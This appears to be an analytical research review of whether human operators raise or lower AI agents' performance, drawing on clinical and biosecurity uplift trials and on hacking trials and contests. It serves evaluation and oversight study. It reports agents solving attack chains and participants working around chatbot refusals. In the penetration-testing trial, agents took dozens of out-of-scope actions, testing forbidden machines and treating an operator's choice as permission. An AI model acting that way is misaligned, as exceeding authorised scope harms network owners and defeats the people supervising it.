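*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use a language model alongside their usual resources. Those physicians had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it, and so about 14 points above those using it.

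That result led Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) to test a more structured collaboration in *From Tool to Teammate*. Their customised GPT-4 assessed each case independently, compared its assessment with the clinician's and commented on where the two differed. The trial involved 70 clinicians and used the same case format and scoring scheme. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who formed their own opinion first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards.

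The paper gives the score for the AI alone as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results, and reports no significant difference from the teams. The AI's score came from only 30 responses, so the comparison could easily have missed a gap of a few points. Structuring the collaboration seems to have removed most of the loss without producing synergy. The transcripts also suggested that the model leaned towards what the clinician had already written, despite instructions to analyse each case independently.

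Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people much more time. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments and worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet. Others could also use several leading models of mid-2025 and compare their answers. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but on many tasks the models did better without the novices:

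| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) |

The comparison was unequal, mostly in the novices' favour. On these four tests the standalone models answered from a single prompt, while the novices had hours, a search engine and a choice of models. These advantages make the large losses in the first two rows more striking. They also make the novices' win in the last row harder to credit to human judgement, especially since a few participants found some of that test's questions posted online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data for it early. However, comparing novices with the best model is harsh, because they could not know beforehand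 which model that would be.

Most of the novices with model access (83.1%) tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the models too little, but the study can't confirm this because it didn't vary deference experimentally.

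Other studies find synergy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they did better than they had by themselves, even on questions the AI could not solve. The gap between GPT-4o and the far weaker Llama-3.1-8B was also much smaller when people used them. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined diagnoses from physicians and language models on more than 2,000 cases, and the mixed groups beat individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models.

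The diagnostic result came from pooling answers rather than letting one member overrule the other. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers statistically combine independent human and AI judgments. In penetration testing, a person and an agent could test the same network separately and merge their reports. The merged report would contain every valid finding from both, so it couldn't score below the better of the two, provided neither disturbs the other's work and reviewers remove the false findings. This requires a second full test, which a fair comparison would have to count.

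### How far this carries over to hacking

When the operator is a weaker hacker than the agent, the meta-analyses suggest that the operator's direction is more likely to lower performance than raise it, but they provide little evidence of how much. Across dozens of experiments with older systems, people working with an AI stronger than themselves did worse on average than the AI alone, and the same loss appeared when physicians and biology novices used language models. The split between points and depth in the trial by Yu and colleagues suggests that an operator can also be weaker than the agent at one part of a job and stronger at another.

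The experiments were quite unlike a hacking run. In most, participants judged each case separately, and the AI's advice was usually a single answer that they could accept or reject. Berger and colleagues counted only two effect sizes, out of 370, from systems that acted unless the person vetoed them. That design is the closest match to an agent that keeps working until somebody interrupts it. All 370 came from laboratory or online settings in which participants had only one task.

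Hacking puzzles also remove one of the main ways in which participants lost points, which was replacing a correct verdict on a hotel review with a wrong one. In a capture-the-flag contest, an operator who doubts a correct flag can submit it and find out, so losses have to come earlier, when the operator delays the agent or redirects it. In a penetration test, an operator can still wrongly reject a correct finding, because somebody must decide which of the agent's findings are real.

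Directing an agent involves many linked decisions, so small error rates can add up. If an operator steps in 50 times during a run, and each intervention has an independent 0.5% chance of ruining it, the chance of a ruined run is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. In real runs the risk is often lower, because the agent may recover from a bad instruction or find another way in. One good intervention can also be very valuable if it supplies a fact that gets the agent past an obstacle blocking everything else. An error rate for single judgments therefore can't be converted into a loss rate for runs without knowing how often interventions ruin a run, how often agents recover, and how often one intervention gets an agent past such an obstacle.

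A hacking agent also loses working time while it waits for its operator. In a typical advice experiment, a participant's hesitation did not delay the AI, because its answer was ready. This difference would make direction more harmful than the advice experiments suggest, at least when time is limited.

The selection rules of the 2024 review probably err in the other direction. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone but can do with the other's help. Some intrusions may be like this, where an operator supplies the one step the agent can't find and the agent does work that would take the operator weeks.

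## Controlled trials of people and agents on the same hacking tasks

Two research projects have scored people and hacking agents on the same targets. In RAND's work, the agents did far better than people using AI, but the agents also ran on newer models. Yu and colleagues gave people and the agent the same model and harness, and the agent's lead was much smaller and disappeared on some measures.

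### People with chatbots

RAND ran its trial of lower-skilled attackers for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, from novices to the technically trained, attempted a set of security challenges. Half of them could use AI. They had eight hours and used leading models of the time as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

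The challenges covered network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three attack chains, each a series of questions that took participants through a whole operation. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Across the chains and skill levels, the gains in completion were generally not statistically significant.

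A sizeable effect on the easiest chain is therefore still possible. Suppose 30% of novices can finish it without AI and 48% with it. A trial would need about 110 novices in each arm, or 220 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. RAND had 157 participants of every skill level, so its trial neither established nor ruled out an 18-point gain.

On the harder chains, the low completion rate was a bigger problem than sample size. When almost nobody finishes, the AI can help people a good deal along the way without changing how many reach the end. It seems to have helped at the start, since novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to continue, without making them much better at what followed. Novices who completed a challenge also did so 2.2 times as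 fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither figure was statistically significant, and both compare only the people who finished, who may have differed between the two arms.

Safeguards also slowed participants somewhat. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could do with chatbots that sometimes refused to help, which is reasonable if attackers face the same refusals.

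### The same challenges with agents

Sperisen and colleagues, who had also worked on the trial, later gave the challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to work around hung processes. The agents solved every challenge, including the chains that nearly all the participants had failed to solve. Model fees totaled less than $20.

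| | People with AI, 2025–26 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of the AI | Chatbot | Agent that runs commands itself |
| Who chose the next step | The participant | The agent |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder attack chains | Almost never completed | All completed |

RAND's summary of the retest does not report the number of runs or the failure rate. The result is good evidence that these agents can solve the challenges, but little evidence of how often they would succeed.

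The runs were also not all independent. In one case, a model found another model's earlier progress on the target and built on it, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding, since real systems may also contain traces of an earlier break-in. However, it means the second model's time and cost are lower than they would have been on a clean target. It doesn't explain the first model's success.

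### From low uplift to low risk

A reader of the first trial might have concluded that the AI posed little danger in the hands of such people. RAND did not go that far, and advised AI companies to avoid enabling new attackers. But the inference from low uplift to low risk is a natural one to make, and it needs three premises:

- People with the AI did little better than people without it.
- Attackers can't get more out of the AI than those people did.
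- The tasks, participants and AI systems in the trial resemble those in the attacks that matter.

If operators lower agents' performance, the premise about attackers fails, even when a trial measures uplift accurately. Suppose people complete 2% of attacks unaided and 4% when they direct an agent, while the agent alone completes 60%. A trial that compares the two groups of people will correctly measure an uplift of two percentage points, but an attacker who lets the agent run unsupervised will succeed 60% of the time.

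RAND's participants did not have that option, because a chatbot needs somebody to carry out its suggestions. The trial included no agents, so it could not have shown people holding back a strong one.

The inference seems fair for 2025, because RAND had asked about lower-skilled attackers, who would mostly have used chatbots that year. But this reasoning limits the conclusion to people who keep using chatbots, and Sperisen and colleagues note that agents are becoming easier to start using, partly because a chatbot can help a novice install one.

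The premise that these trials resemble real attacks is weak for reasons unrelated to human direction. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One pointed out that researchers have to pick a few routes to a harmful outcome, and that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Researchers also can't recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals, whose motives differ.

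An interviewee at an AI company expected complete novices to show little uplift simply because they didn't know how to use the tool, and thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Another interviewee, who was working on a cybersecurity study, saw a model start refusing more requests during planning and had no way to get the earlier version back.

The resemblance also fades with time. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that readers confuse how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. Repeating a human trial for every new model is rarely practical because it means recruiting everyone again, whereas rerunning the agents costs far less. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations on 1 December 2026 to reassess their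 cyber risk after two models solved AISI's hardest range, which contained no planted flaw. A null result from chatbots of August 2025 is poor evidence about attackers who can use models like those.

An agent's success does not by itself show that it is very dangerous, either, because nobody was watching RAND's targets for intruders or trying to shut intruders out. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may be strengthening defenders at the same time, and they want future tests to include people or systems that fight back. Until then, an agent's solo score is best read as a measure of what it can do to a vulnerable, undefended system.

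### Newer models or absent operators

The contrast between RAND's two studies looks like strong evidence that people hold agents back, but the model and the harness changed along with the human role. Write C₂₀₂₅ for the success of people with the 2025 chatbots, T₂₀₂₅ for people directing agents built on those same models, and A for agents alone. The gap that RAND observed then breaks down as

A₂₀₂₆ − C₂₀₂₅ = (A₂₀₂₆ − A₂₀₂₅) + (A₂₀₂₅ − T₂₀₂₅) + (T₂₀₂₅ − C₂₀₂₅)

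The three differences on the right are model progress, the loss from human direction, and the gain from having an agent instead of a chat window. RAND measured A₂₀₂₆ and C₂₀₂₅ but not A₂₀₂₅ or T₂₀₂₅, so the two reports determine only the sum of these differences. That sum is compatible with human direction causing a large loss, having no effect, or even helping.

The participants had models from August 2025 or earlier, and the retest used models available in April 2026. AISI's estimates give some idea of how much models improved in between. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task that models can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over eight months, the length would have grown about twofold on the slower estimate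 and a little over threefold on the faster one.

A threefold improvement would explain the whole result if the 2025 models could nearly complete the harder chains, but not if a chain was ten times too long for them.

Agents have also improved a lot with no change in the human role. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, through two simulated networks. Newer models got further, and every model generation did better with more computing time, with no sign of levelling off. Nobody directed any of these runs, so the improvement can't have come from removing an operator. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview also did better than the one AISI had tested before, and was the first to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges.

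Still, people using AI can score below models of the same generation working alone, at least on biology questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, biology novices often scored below the models alone, even though they had used much the same models. One newer model, Claude Opus 4, became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it and it made no significant difference. The novices had also gained a great deal from AI, so an evaluator can underestimate an AI system whether uplift is large or small.

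The closest comparison for hacking is the trial by Yu and colleagues, which used the same model and harness on both sides. People directing the agent scored 13% fewer points than the agent did alone. In RAND's comparison, almost none of the people succeeded, while the agents succeeded completely. The tasks were different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap was far smaller when people had the same agent. Newer models and the move from chatbots to agents probably explain most of RAND's gap. Human direction may also have contributed, but RAND's data can't show how much.

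Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would measure model progress, and it would cost little if the companies still offer those models. Giving new participants Claude Code with the 4.6 models would only partly measure the direction effect. The agents already solve every challenge, so an operator could lower the success rate but not raise it. Testing whether operators can help would require harder challenges.

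### The same agent with and without people

Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people with penetration-testing experience and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by level of experience. They then randomly chose which member of each pair would have AI. In each group, 13 people had at least a sustained record of independent testing and one had only basic project experience. Everyone worked for eight hours on an identical copy of a network, knowing only an entry address and the scope they had permission to test. The network had an outer zone that anyone could reach and three internal zones behind a firewall.

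The AI was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model the researchers picked partly because it seldom interrupted authorised testing on safety grounds. Refusals should therefore have hindered these participants less than they hindered RAND's. The solo agent had the same configuration, target, scope and testing budget.

| Outcome | People without AI | People directing the agent | Agent alone (one run) | Direction effect |
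|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (mean) | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 | −10.05 |
| Findings (mean) | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 | −6.7 |
| Reached internal machines | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No | Positive |
| Out-of-scope actions (mean) | 0.4 | 25.25 | 73 | −47.75 (fewer is better) |

AI clearly helped people here. The person with AI had both a higher score and more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs. The extra points came mostly from serious weaknesses. People with AI averaged 9.4 high or critical findings, compared with 4.1 for people without it.

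However, the averages hide some very good testers who worked without AI. One of them got the highest score in the trial, 158, which was more than twice the agent's score. The best score with AI was 135. People without AI also made 16 distinct findings that nobody with AI made, including ten of high severity and one critical.

Operators differed just as much. Two of them used the same model and harness and about 500 million tokens each, but one scored 12 and the other 135. These scores were 64 points below and 59 points above the agent's only solo run, so the average direction effect of −10 describes neither operator. Operators who intervened more often tended to score higher, which is evidence against the idea that every intervention lowers the score. However, a run that is going well also gives its operator more to do.

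### Why the outcome decides the sign

The agent's lead depends on how heavily the scoring rewards the number of findings. The agent had 44% more findings than the average operator but only 15% more points, because its findings averaged about 3.5 points each and the operators' findings about 4.3.

The solo agent did worse than the human operators at reaching the internal network. It kept working on one application in the outer zone, where it found many weaknesses but no way further in, and this left less of its eight hours for looking elsewhere. Of the 13 operators who got in, 12 did so through a different application, in some cases after telling the agent to change targets.

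Some people with AI got further into the network than an agent that outscored them. The median score among the 20 people with AI was 56.5, so at least ten scored that or less. Only seven failed to reach an internal machine. Therefore, at least three people reached the internal network and still finished about 20 points or more behind the agent, which never left the outer zone.

The overall verdict depends on how many points an evaluator gives for reaching the internal network. A bonus of B points would raise the operators' average by 0.65B, because 65% of them got there, and would add nothing to the agent's score. It would cancel the agent's 10.05-point lead when 0.65B = 10.05, which makes B about 15.5 points. Two critical findings are worth 16. So if breaking into the internal network matters more than two critical findings in the outer zone, and the solo run was typical, the operators in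 this trial helped.

For a study of misuse, depth is probably the better outcome to measure, because an intruder who already has one way into the outer zone gains little from finding more. The number of weaknesses matters more to the network's owner, who has to fix each one.

People with AI also took more out-of-scope actions than people without it. Yu and colleagues counted each operation on a forbidden machine, and each scan of a forbidden part of the network, as one action. The 20 people with AI took 505 of these actions, compared with eight for the 20 people without it, and 15 people with AI took at least one, compared with two without it. Four people with AI accounted for 87% of the total. But when the researchers left out those four and their matched partners, 11 of the remaining 16 people with AI had still gone out of scope, compared with two of the 16 without it.

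Giving testers an agent made out-of-scope activity far more common. Putting a tester in charge of an agent may have made it rarer, because the agent's solo run went out of scope 73 times and 16 of the 20 operators had lower counts. The first comparison is a concern for clients deciding whether a human tester should use AI, while the second is relevant to those choosing between an unattended agent and a supervised one.

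Supervision did not reliably keep the agent within scope. One participant asked the agent to check connections to two permitted parts of the network, and it found a third, forbidden part and tested that as well. Another participant chose an out-of-scope target from a list of options the agent had proposed. The agent treated the choice as permission and continued even after identifying the target as outside the original scope. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope in software, by checking each command against a list of permitted targets, instead of relying on instructions or human supervision.

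The agent took about 48 more out-of-scope actions than the average operator, so an evaluator who deducted only 0.21 points for each one would cancel its ten-point lead.

### What one autonomous run can support

All the table's estimates of the effect of human direction depend on a single run in which the agent scored 76 points with nobody directing it. One run is not enough to show that it usually scores that high.

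As a rough check, suppose human direction made no difference, so that the agent's solo run was in effect a 21st draw from the same spread of results as the 20 operators' scores. At least two operators, with 126 and 135, scored higher than the agent, so it ranked third out of 21 at best. A random draw would rank third or better one time in seven. Even if the agent had beaten every operator, luck alone would have produced that result one time in 21, so no score from a single run could have been strong evidence that the operators lowered the average.

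The agent's failure to reach the internal network is just as inconclusive. An agent with the operators' 65% success rate would still fail in about a third of solo runs. Yu and colleagues conclude that deeper penetration remains difficult in their set-up without human involvement, but one failure cannot establish that. The conclusion is plausible, because the records show the agent persisting with an application that led nowhere. But nearly all the successful operators got in through the same other application, and an agent that happened to concentrate on that one might have got in alone.

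More runs would have settled this cheaply. Ten solo runs with no successes would have put the agent's true success rate below about 26%, well short of the operators' 65%. Model fees in the trial were about 5% of participants' pay, or roughly $7.50 per participant, so ten more solo runs with similar usage would have cost about $75 and taken 80 hours on the test machines. Repeated runs would not have removed the differences in the opening instructions, which each operator wrote for themselves.

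The agent's solo run is most useful for estimating what a complete novice could do. A novice could presumably start the same agent, leave it running for eight hours and get a similar result, with many weaknesses found in the outer zone and, if that run was typical, no way into the internal network. Every participant in the trial had some experience of penetration testing, and the best of them, with or without AI, scored far more than the agent's 76 points, so that score is not an upper limit for a skilled attacker.

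## Hacking competitions that included assisted teams and autonomous agents

Contests supply far more runs than the controlled trials do, because dozens or even hundreds of teams attempt the same puzzles. However, entrants choose whether to use AI, which AI to use and how closely to direct it. Tang and colleagues and Xi and colleagues studied contests in which the best autonomous agents solved more puzzles than most human teams, many of which had AI help. But the agents and the teams differed in so many other ways that we can't tell from the results how much human direction contributed.

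### Twelve agent entries in a student contest

Tang and colleagues studied a 24-hour contest on a university campus. Of its 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and received a chat assistant that let them use Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The researchers also ran four harnesses on the same 17 puzzles, each with the same three models, which made 12 autonomous entries.

The best entry, a proprietary agent running on Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points and would have come second among the human teams. The published solve rates imply that there were 43 of these teams, so only one of them beat it. Two other entries would have placed third and fifth. The rest did worse, some of them much worse:

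| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 4,900 | 4,300 | 1,100 |
| Claude Code | 4,600 | 3,500 | 1,100 |
| NYU agent | 3,000 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| Cybench agent | 900 | 600 | 300 |

Some of these scores come straight from the paper, and the others follow from the number of puzzles each entry solved at each difficulty. (An appendix gives the NYU agent a best score of 4,300, which doesn't fit the seven puzzles it solved.)

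With Sonnet 4.5, the choice of harness made a difference of 4,000 points, more than half of the points available. Academic researchers built the two weaker harnesses for contests like this one, yet a general coding assistant beat both. The choice of harness can therefore determine whether people seem to help or hurt. A team that scored 3,000 points with AI did much better than the Cybench agent and much worse than the proprietary one, although both agents used the same model. Hardware may also have contributed a little to the difference, since the proprietary agent ran on a 64-core server and Claude Code on an eight-core virtual machine.

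The best entry reached its final score after running for about four hours and used about $95 in model fees. The average times per puzzle add up to nearly 15 hours for all 17, so the agent presumably spent most of its time on the five puzzles it failed.

### Which puzzles favoured people

Tang and colleagues report that agents did better than people in every category except reverse engineering, where a contestant has to work out what a compiled program does. Their category gaps are sums over puzzles, so a category with more puzzles can look more lopsided than it is. Averages give smaller gaps:

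| Category | Puzzles | Human teams | All 12 agent entries | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 3 | 47% | 50% | 3 of 3 |
| Forensics | 4 | 33% | 44% | 3 of 4 |
| Web | 2 | 7% | 21% | 2 of 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 | 20% | 17% | 2 of 3 |
| Other | 5 | 17% | 28% | 2 of 5 |

Agents did best when they could solve a puzzle by writing and running a script. They had more trouble when a puzzle required complicated tools or a long exchange with a server. But results varied a lot within categories. Human teams did better than agents on one cryptography puzzle (63% against 33%) and worse on another (51% against 75%).

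The paper takes these differences as a sign that people and agents have complementary strengths. That may be true of the average agent entry, but there is little sign of it for the best agent. According to the solve rates for individual puzzles, that agent solved all 12 puzzles that more than one human team solved. Of the five it failed, nobody solved three, and only one human team solved each of the other two. Pooling the agent's flags with those of all 43 human teams would therefore have added only two puzzles.

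People could still have helped the agent on puzzles that neither could solve alone, and its developers later guided it to solve two of the five it had failed. But the scoreboard provides little evidence that a typical contestant knew something the best agent didn't.

### Why second place is not a direction effect

The study participants had only a chat assistant, so human direction was not the only influence on their scores. The ranking also covers all contestants, including the 54 outside the study.

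Many of the 41 participants were beginners. Thirty-four were undergraduates, 17 had never entered such a contest before, and only three rated their security knowledge as expert. Experience with AI seems to have mattered too. Among participants who knew little about security but had often used AI on security puzzles, 64% reached middling or high scores. Among those with little experience of either, 85% solved at most one puzzle. These are associations in a small group, but they suggest that practised users would have narrowed the gap.

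The agents had some advantages too, besides their three attempts at each puzzle. Claude Code's results come from whichever of six prompts worked best, so they partly reflect hindsight. The proprietary agent's developers ran it themselves, and Tang and colleagues had approached them because it was among the best in an earlier contest. The extra attempts probably matter least, since human teams could also start again as often as they liked within 24 hours.

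### Contestants who chose their own level of autonomy

In the 2025 CSAW contest, Xi and colleagues let each team decide how much to direct its AI. The main track had 16 puzzles and lasted ten days. Human-in-the-loop teams consulted a model and ran the tools themselves. Autonomous teams built or adapted an agent and let it run on its own. Hybrid teams also used an agent but stepped in selectively, often when it got stuck.

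| | Human in the loop | Autonomous | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean puzzles solved | 2.7 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Range | 1 to 8 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 9 |
| Cryptography | 26 of 68 (38%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Web | 15 of 51 (29%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Reverse engineering | 6 of 51 (12%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Binary exploitation | 4 of 85 (5%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
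| Miscellaneous | 3 of 17 (18%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

The category rows count each team's chance at each puzzle, so two teams facing three web puzzles had six chances. Two figures in the paper don't match its own counts. It reports that the hybrid teams averaged 60% in cryptography, but the counts give 75%. It also reports an average of 2.7 solves per human-in-the-loop team, but the counts add up to 54 solves, or 3.2 per team. Neither correction changes the order of the three groups' overall averages.

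Human-in-the-loop teams solved 2.8 fewer puzzles than autonomous teams, but hybrid teams solved 2.2 more. The hybrid teams are the better match for an operator directing an agent, because the human-in-the-loop teams ran the tools by hand. The hybrid teams' result is weak evidence that human direction helps.

Web puzzles were the only category in which autonomous teams had a higher success rate than hybrid teams. Xi and colleagues suggest that a person adds little because an agent already handles the cycle of sending a request and reading the response. This is plausible, and the best agent in the university contest also solved every web puzzle. But at CSAW, autonomous teams solved three out of six and hybrid teams three out of nine, so one fewer autonomous solve would have made both rates 33%. In reverse engineering, autonomous teams solved nothing and hybrid teams solved four out of nine,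 a bigger difference in the other direction, though it is based on equally few teams.

Two of the three hybrid teams solved nine puzzles each, more than any of the 19 non-hybrid teams. This is unlikely to be luck, because if the hybrid teams were no different from the rest, they would take both top places in only about one contest in 77. Differences in skill are a much better explanation, since the teams chose their own mode. Xi and colleagues warn that teams with more autonomous set-ups probably had more security experience, engineering capacity and familiarity with language models.

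The contest's rules may have strengthened this selection, because they gave teams that could build an agent a reason to do so. Organisers offered up to 25% bonus credit for autonomous or customised agents with detailed records, even if those agents solved nothing. The solve counts in the table exclude this bonus, but the final placings can't be used to compare modes because they include it.

Teams also chose their own models. Among human-in-the-loop teams, 57.9% mentioned using a Claude model and 36.8% a GPT model, and some used several. Effort probably varied too. In 29 of 48 human-in-the-loop conversations, the participant left nearly all the problem-solving to the model. These conversations averaged fewer than two rounds, and a participant who asks once for a solution and then gives up has hardly directed the AI.

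The comparison also includes only the 22 of 38 teams that solved at least one puzzle and documented it. Because the groups are so small, leaving out one team could change a group's average considerably. One more autonomous team with no solves would have lowered that group's average from 5.5 to 3.7.

The organisers did at least enforce the distinction between autonomous and assisted entries. They invalidated an autonomous submission in which a person had told the agent which weaknesses to exploit, because nobody could tell what the agent would have found unaided. They also plan to have the same team solve puzzles with and without human direction. That would remove most of the differences in skill between groups, provided both runs use the same agent and the team doesn't carry over what it learned from the first run.

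### Assisted people against unassisted people

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training, has published much larger comparisons. Its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 lasted 72 hours and had 36 puzzles. According to the *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one puzzle. The AI teams connected their agents to the contest through a standard interface, and people oversaw the agents' work.

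Of the AI teams, 87 solved at least one puzzle (73%), compared with 441 of the human-only teams (46%). Among the teams that solved anything, AI teams solved 27% of the puzzles and human-only teams 16%. The company's most prominent figure is that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high. Analysts divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each puzzle, then averaged the 36 ratios. This stops popular puzzles from dominating the result, but it gives a lot of weight to puzzles that hardly any human team solved. Multiplying the 27% and 16% by each group's share of teams that solved anything gives a ratio of about 2.7.

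Whichever figure is better, it measures T − H, the gain over people working without AI. Nobody entered the same agents without oversight, so NeuroGrid has no separate score for A, and its results can't show whether the overseers helped. The best AI team solved 32 puzzles, and its human members may have supplied several of those solves or kept the agent from solving a few more.

It is also unclear how closely the teams supervised their agents. The proprietary agent that Tang and colleagues tested had been one of NeuroGrid's top performers, and it can run alone or with human guidance. If some of the 120 teams let their agents run freely while others steered them closely, the average combines autonomous and human-guided performance.

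Even the gain over unassisted people may not be due to AI. A team that has connected an agent to a contest has already put in some work, whereas more than half of the human-only teams that tried a puzzle never solved one. The AI teams' advantage also shrank among stronger competitors, from 3.2 times over the whole field to 1.69 times in the top 5% of each group, though that top 5% includes only about six AI teams. The drop could be because AI helped weak teams most or because the human-only field contained more casual entrants.

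The best human-only team solved all 36 puzzles, four more than the best AI team. This is limited evidence that humans were better, because there were eight times as many human-only teams. If the two groups had been equally good, a human-only team would still have won 89% of the time. A more informative result is that at least one human-only team solved three puzzles that none of the 120 AI teams solved.

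The published accounts also differ on speed. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster than human-only teams across all teams that solved a puzzle, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams were slightly slower. In these accounts, the top AI teams were several times faster than the top human-only teams.

A later Hack The Box report, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, covers the company's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for corporate security teams. In that contest, 54 teams had a total of 93 accounts registered for agents. Of the top 25 teams, 17 (68%) had agent accounts, compared with 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th (21%).

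The company says this association doesn't prove that agents caused the stronger performance. Pogorelec (2026) observes in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that agents mostly went to the teams that needed the least help. Agent accounts also submitted only 4.2% of all flags, though this is more than their 2.7% share of accounts. An account's name doesn't show who did the work, since a person may have guided the agent to a flag, or used a model privately and submitted the flag under their own name.

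Hack The Box sells training in directing AI, so it has a commercial interest in how readers interpret these results. In its NeuroGrid briefing, the company tells corporate security chiefs to invest in such training and says that combinations of people and AI win at every skill level. The data do show that assisted teams beat unassisted ones on average, but they can't show that a combination beats an agent alone. The 2026 brief correctly adds that neither benchmark supports removing human oversight, though neither tested the effect of removing it.

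An earlier Hack The Box contest, held in April 2025, did include autonomous agents. Five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, and the best finished just outside the top 20, according to *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026). *Skill or Shortcut?* reports 403 human teams, while The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives roughly 150, presumably using a stricter definition of taking part. This contest compared A with H, while NeuroGrid compared T with H. Their results can't be combined to work out T − A because the puzzles, models and competitors were all different.

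The April contest also shows that an "autonomous" entry can take a lot of human work before it starts. One team spent about 500 hours building its agent, while another spent 17 hours improving prompts for existing agents. This work doesn't count as human direction because it happened before the run. But an operator directing a hastily built agent may do worse than a carefully built agent working alone because of the difference in preparation, rather than anything the operator did during the run.

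### The missing comparison in 2026

No contest held in 2026 appears to have published results for assisted and autonomous entries running on the same model. The closest was Codegate, a South Korean contest whose final took place in July. An "AI hacker" from the university KAIST competed there against human teams and was in seventh place during the first day, as 김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, reported. It finished 18th, according to 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*. Only 20 teams had qualified for its division, according to 박 (2026), in *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*.

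The human finalists had AI too, and 유 attributes the win largely to combining several AI models. The Codegate result therefore suggests that skilled people with AI can beat an autonomous agent by a wide margin, which fits the hybrid teams' success at CSAW. It doesn't show that human direction would have improved the KAIST agent's performance. The finalists had qualified from a field of 3,333 entrants and could use any models they liked. Strong hackers with better models might have finished ahead of the agent even if their direction had made their own AI solve fewer challenges.

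The agent's fall from seventh place resembles Claude's fall in an invitation-only contest for technology companies in June 2025. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and rose to fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th out of about 180 teams. Agents seem to solve what they can quickly and then stall, while people keep making progress, so the length of a contest can determine which side appears stronger.

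Two other competitions involved agents, but the reports on them do not compare people directing an agent with the same agent working alone. Finalists in South Korea's AI hacking defence contest used four domestically built models, and one task required them to build an agent that solved security problems by itself, according to 안's *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최* (2026). The International Capture the Flag contest in March also introduced tasks involving agents, according to ACTION's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026).

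Future contests will also need harder puzzles, because an operator can't raise the score when every team solves everything. At picoCTF, a large student contest, the top 50 teams in 2026 all solved every puzzle, so organisers could rank them only by speed. Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most likely reason, though they couldn't see which tools contestants used.

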